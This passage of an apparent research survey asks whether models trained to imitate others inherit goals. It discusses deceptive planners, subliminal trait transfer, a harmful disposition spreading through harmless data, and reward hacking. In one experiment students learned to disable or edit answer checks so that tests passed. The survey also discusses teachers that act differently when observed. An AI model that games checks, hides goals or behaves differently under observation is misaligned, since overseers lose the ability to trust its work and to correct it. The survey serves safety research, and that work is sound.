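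Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that they were offered only to show that deceptive alignment might occur. They also doubt that the planner would acquire the beliefs it needs. It exists only because it helps the network predict people, which requires it to understand the computation it is part of but not to think of itself as something that persists after the next parameter update. It has never seen the network affect the outside world, and no fact of physics determines which later computation counts as "itself". A student trained on internet text would certainly have read descriptions of how engineers train neural networks, but Cohen and Hutter argue that applying them to itself wouldn't improve its predictions.

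Their last objection is that training would erode the planner. Another part of the network must work out what a person would do. During training the planner always approves that part's answer, so a constant "yes" would work just as well. The network could make better use of the planner's parameters, for instance to recognize unusual cases, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose them. The planner has no good way to resist, because its only real choice is whether to approve.

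A small calculation shows where the erosion has to come from. Let $g$ be the weight the network gives to the honest prediction, and suppose it is a logistic function of an internal number $x$ that the planner controls. Then

$$\frac{dg}{dx} = g\,(1-g)$$

which is only 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999. As long as the planner keeps approving, the loss exerts almost no pull on the parameters behind $x$, whether to preserve them or remove them. What remains is competition from other uses, along with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 0.01% per step, a parameter that nothing maintains loses half its size in about 6,900 steps, while a simple constant can take over the job of keeping $g$ high.

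Parameters that serve both the planner and the prediction are harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter offer the analogy of a network that learns to identify the subjects of images and the artists in audio recordings, then trains only on images and gets worse at audio. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design, since some designs use the same parameters in several places. The argument also doesn't establish how quickly the planner would degrade, so one that appeared late in training might still be there at the end. It still makes lasting deception look unlikely under pure cloning, because the deceptive planner would have to persist through a long period in which it contributes nothing.

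### People with overwhelming power

In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and Hutter, a critic agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but rejected their main reason for thinking so. The critic argued that people have never gained total control over humanity because they couldn't, which is little evidence of whether they would want to. There are no data on what a person with that much power would do, so a student that acquired it would be far outside its training distribution.

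A defender answered that people's desire for more tends to fade as they get richer. Someone with \$10 million has little reason to take risks for \$10 trillion, and a good imitator would be equally content. The critic accepted that imitators would probably avoid large risks, but guessed that at least a tenth of people would take \$10 trillion without others' consent if they safely could. The critic thought imitators are safe mainly because they won't be very powerful.

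The critic is right that ability and desire are different. As in the orchard example, if a planner never had time for a harvest, the fact that it never planted a tree tells us nothing about whether it would plant one given the time. The defender's evidence is still relevant, because people vary enormously in wealth and power and we can see how behavior changes across that range. But the defender has to extrapolate well beyond the most powerful person on record. The claim that few people would choose human extinction requires less extrapolation than the claim that few would seize control, and of the two, Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction needs only the first.

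### When the teacher is a trained optimizer

All of this assumes that the teacher is safe to copy. If the teacher is itself a trained optimizer, the main argument implies only that a good student will be about as safe as its teacher. Cohen and Hutter regard agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods as a serious threat to humanity, and a perfect copy of such an agent would behave the same way.

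Their reply to Krueger also loses its support. They doubted that anyone could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognize them. An engineer who records a program that has solved the counter game gets such a dataset without having to recognize optimal actions. Recordings of strong game-playing programs come close. For these teachers, "take the best action for X" fits all the data, so a preference for simplicity would favor the optimal planner in every context. The student then differs from the teacher only where the teacher has limits that the recordings don't show. If the teacher learned from reward in ten-step episodes, its engineers may not know whether the teacher itself has a horizon.

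A program doesn't carry out a plan just because one of its subroutines computed it, and this is true whatever the teacher. It is less reassuring when the teacher is an artificial agent, because engineers usually record such an agent in order to run the student in its place, with the student's outputs connected to the same controls.

The erosion argument also still holds, but only for goals that don't affect the student's outputs during training. A goal that helps predict the teacher does affect them, and training will strengthen it however harmful it is. A teacher might behave well when observed and badly otherwise. If the recordings include both behaviors, the loss rewards the student for copying the switch. If they include only the good behavior, erosion works against any hidden goal in the student, unless something in the teacher's outputs conveys that goal, as may happen between language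 models. The objection about beliefs also becomes weaker. To predict an agent that reasons about its own training, the student needs to represent that reasoning, so ideas that were useless for predicting most human writing now lower the loss.

Engineers can put an artificial teacher in a simulated position of great power, record what it does and add the recording to the student's data, whereas they can't give a human teacher power over all of humanity to see what happens. The added data would fill the gap the critic pointed out if the teacher behaves in the simulation as it would with real power, which a deceptive teacher that recognized the simulation would not do.

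## Language models trained on the outputs of goal-directed models

Developers often train one language model on text that another wrote. The student may gain a skill (something it can do when asked) or a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way). To gain a goal in the sense used earlier, it would also have to reach the same outcome by new means when the usual ones fail. Most experiments have measured skills and dispositions.

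### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard replies that contain anything except numbers. They train the student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining replies without the prompt about cats. The student may then name cats as its favorite animal more often than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' own runs, which used wolves instead of cats and 10,000 lists, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

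Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose a small amount of training moves the teacher's parameters by $\Delta$. Its outputs on a list of numbers then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first gradient step, of size $\eta$, is approximately

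$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the data are about. If the teacher's change was a gradient step toward liking owls, the student's step either moves the student toward liking owls too or leaves its preference unchanged.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is $u + v$, and its output on number lists is $2u - v$. Training the teacher to like owls moves it to $u = v = 0.1$, which raises its number output to 0.1. A student that starts at zero and takes one step of size 0.2 to match that number output reaches $u = 0.04$ and $v = -0.02$. This matches the teacher's number output exactly and raises the student's liking for owls to 0.02. If the student were a different model,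 whose liking for owls was $v - u$, the same step would reduce that liking to −0.06. The argument therefore holds only if each parameter has the same effect in the teacher and the student.

The argument covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the effect lasts through a whole training run, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's other three outputs, using only images of random noise.

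Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. Its training steps pointed very slightly toward better classification, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three meaningless outputs just as well. In this case, a small component repeated over many steps was enough to transfer a skill from teacher to student.

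### How much a shared starting point matters

A student language model doesn't always need the same starting point as its teacher for this kind of transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models to prefer an animal, then had them generate numbers for students to copy. They compared these students with controls that had copied an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

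| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Each row has more successes than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. Part of the signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between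 different models is also possible when the prompts cover many subjects, which gives the teacher's text more ways to carry information.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

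The preference also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training did so only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. A preference that weakens this much without the original prompt is unlikely to be a goal that the student carries from one situation to another.

### Liking cats or thinking about cats

Most of these experiments use only teachers that like something, so they can't show whether the student has learned the preference or just the topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) added teachers that hated it instead. They trained each student on 100,000 lists of numbers. When asked what animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. This suggests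 that the students had mostly learned the topic rather than the preference.

The result depends on the trait. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite color in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it, so something about the teacher's attitude transferred in that case. But students can also shift toward related traits, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a related trait sometimes gains more than the teacher's own trait. Nief and colleagues likewise report that students of wolf-loving teachers often name the wolverine.

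Even a clear preference in such answers shows only that the student tends to say certain things. To show that a goal had transferred, researchers would need a blocked-route test, such as one where the student chooses pictures for a website but the folder of cat pictures is missing.

Students can also acquire more serious dispositions from harmless-looking data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow setting, such as medical advice, using 4,100 training prompts per setting. Students that started from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. They also began giving responses that another language model classified as harmful but coherent.

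The transfer was weakest when the students copied the teacher's written responses. It was stronger when they matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and about equally strong when they wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored each token. A student can therefore acquire the disposition without training on the teacher's text. In further tests, Askin and colleagues kept the teacher the same and changed the data, for example by using math problems. The data affected how much misbehavior transferred, but the teacher determined which types of request produced the most misbehavior. For example, if a teacher gave bad advice, its students did worst on requests for advice.

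These results make Cohen and Hutter's erosion argument less reassuring. When teacher and student share a starting point, a hidden trait may affect ordinary-looking outputs enough for training to strengthen it. However, the experiments didn't show that the students planned toward harm. The students gave bad responses one at a time, which could also reflect a change in the character they simulate.

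### Copying a model that exploits its tests

A disposition to exploit scoring is closer to a goal, because a high score is an outcome that a model can reach in different ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on many examples of low-stakes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports that the models then exploited scoring in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes this as evidence that learned hacking transfers to new settings.

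A model that exploits new kinds of scoring may have the goal of getting high scores, or it may have a broader disposition to cut corners. The unrelated harmful behavior favors the second explanation, because a model whose only goal was high scores would have no reason to misbehave where nothing was scored. A direct test would be to give the model a task with a flaw in the scoring, fix the flaw partway through, and check whether the model looks for another.

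*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking from a teacher to its students. The student receives one file containing an arithmetic puzzle and another containing a program that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the check passes anyway. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 teacher attempts that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats.

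After copying these attempts, the students almost never cheated, as one would expect of a faithful clone. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B then cheated on 96% of puzzles, though it had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after it had copied the cheats. Only two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat.

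The retraining process that Douglas and colleagues analyzed shows how so few examples could matter. If cheating always passes the check and honest attempts pass half the time, each round of retraining on successful attempts doubles the student's odds of cheating. Ten rounds raise the probability of cheating from 1.2% to about 93%, while a student that never cheats stays at zero. Real reinforcement learning works somewhat differently, but it also depends on the student trying the action.

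Copying therefore seems to have taught Qwen2.5-7B a method of cheating, and the later reward led the model to use it. When this model cheated, it almost always disabled the check, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. The two models differ in size, so the comparison is loose. o4-mini had cheated as a fallback when it couldn't solve the puzzle, but Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate of 96% looks more like a fixed habit. Khalifa and colleagues also report that some models gave up correct solutions in favor of cheating.

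Reinforcement learning also spread the cheating beyond one puzzle format to ordinary programming problems. A student's low rate of cheating after behavioral cloning is therefore weak evidence about what it will do after further training. Filtering the training data by test results won't remove successful cheats, because they pass the tests.

### Abilities that the outputs don't show

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that a model's hidden abilities often don't match its visible outputs. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters, to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages.

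Both students came to match their teacher almost perfectly. When each was then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual model learned quickly, while the one that started from random parameters learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The same happened with models that could add and subtract but were not supposed to multiply or divide. One student still contained an ability that the other lacked, even though the two could not be told apart by their loss.

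Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had the unwanted ability but had learned to suppress it. A student with random initial parameters that copied such a teacher behaved like it but took much longer to relearn the suppressed ability. When the student instead started from a mixture of the teacher's parameters and noise, more noise generally made relearning slower. The method worked less well when the teacher had suppressed the ability poorly, presumably because its outputs still showed some of the ability.

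These experiments tested skills, but they suggest that a student trained from random parameters is unlikely to acquire a hidden goal that has no effect on the teacher's outputs. They also suggest that if a student already has a hidden goal, it may keep that goal even after learning to match a harmless teacher. The bilingual student kept its Korean ability through training that pushed its Korean outputs toward those of a model that knew no Korean, so a hidden ability can erode slowly. However, a goal might not behave like knowledge of a language, and nobody in this study tried to remove a goal.

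Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with subliminal learning because their randomly initialized students did not share their teachers' initial parameters. The digit classifier's student, which gained a hidden skill from its teacher, did. In practice, students usually fall between these cases, since developers tend to start from a pretrained model that may or may not be related to the teacher.

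### Students of reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1's developers made smaller students by training existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of its output, without using reinforcement learning on the students. These students are therefore a fairly clean case of cloning a teacher that learned from reward.

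Language models trained on the outputs of goal-directed models clearly gain a skill. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) says that training small models to copy a large model's written reasoning takes less compute than reinforcement learning and teaches them to reason more effectively. Like the students trained on search traces, these models can use the steps they write to reach an answer.

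Copying also brings some of the student's internal processing closer to the teacher's. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the reasoning of one of R1's students. The researchers ranked the sentences in 128 pieces of reasoning by how much attention each model gave them. In one comparison, the correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings rose from 0.70 before training to 0.78 after. Most of the agreement existed before training, and attending to the same sentences doesn't show that the student shares the teacher's goal.

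The closest comparison of a teacher and student acting over many steps comes from programming. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the action sequences of ten AI agents fixing software. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had learned from recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the student's and teacher's patterns of action was 0.25, about half the usual difference between two agents. Both the student and the teacher were also unusually likely to run a test right after creating a file.

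This shows that habits passed from teacher to student. The student may run a test after creating a file as a step toward working software, or it may have copied the sequence without using the result. Breaking the test program would help distinguish these explanations.

*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learned robot planning from GPT-4o. On eleven short missions, the teacher produced a correct plan every time, the student 72.7% of the time, and the original Llama model 9.2% of the time. The student often failed to adjust its plan properly when the map changed. A weak goal could explain this, but so could the student's small size or the lack of long plans in its training data.

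*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found a similar contrast between training methods. When a tool returned a fatal error, agents trained on examples gave an unsupported answer as if nothing had gone wrong, while agents trained by reinforcement learning noticed the error but often made up an answer anyway. The first behavior looks like following a memorized sequence of steps, and the second looks more like trying to complete the task, though not to answer correctly. The agents were not teacher-student pairs, so the contrast only suggests what copying might fail to transfer.

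There is also little evidence on whether these students exploit flaws in scoring as their teachers do. Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a relative of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without first learning to copy examples, exploited flaws in 13.9% of test runs. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same design and pretraining but then learned mainly from examples, did so in 0.6%. Thaman didn't test any of R1's students.

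Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the Countdown-Code experiment, provides indirect evidence. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that it learned to reason by copying a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues directly rewarded it for passing the check, it learned to cheat only after it had also copied o4-mini's attempts. Copying the larger, reward-trained model was therefore not enough to make Qwen3-8B exploit this flaw, but nobody measured how often the larger model would have cheated.

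No published study appears to directly compare the goal-directedness of a reasoning model and its student. R1 and its Llama student would be good subjects because the original Llama model is available as a baseline. Researchers could give all three models a task with several possible routes and block the usual one partway through. They would also need to check that each model could follow the other routes when told to. If the student and the original Llama followed those routes equally well when told to, but the student found a new route more often after the block, copying R1 would have transferred some of its persistence.
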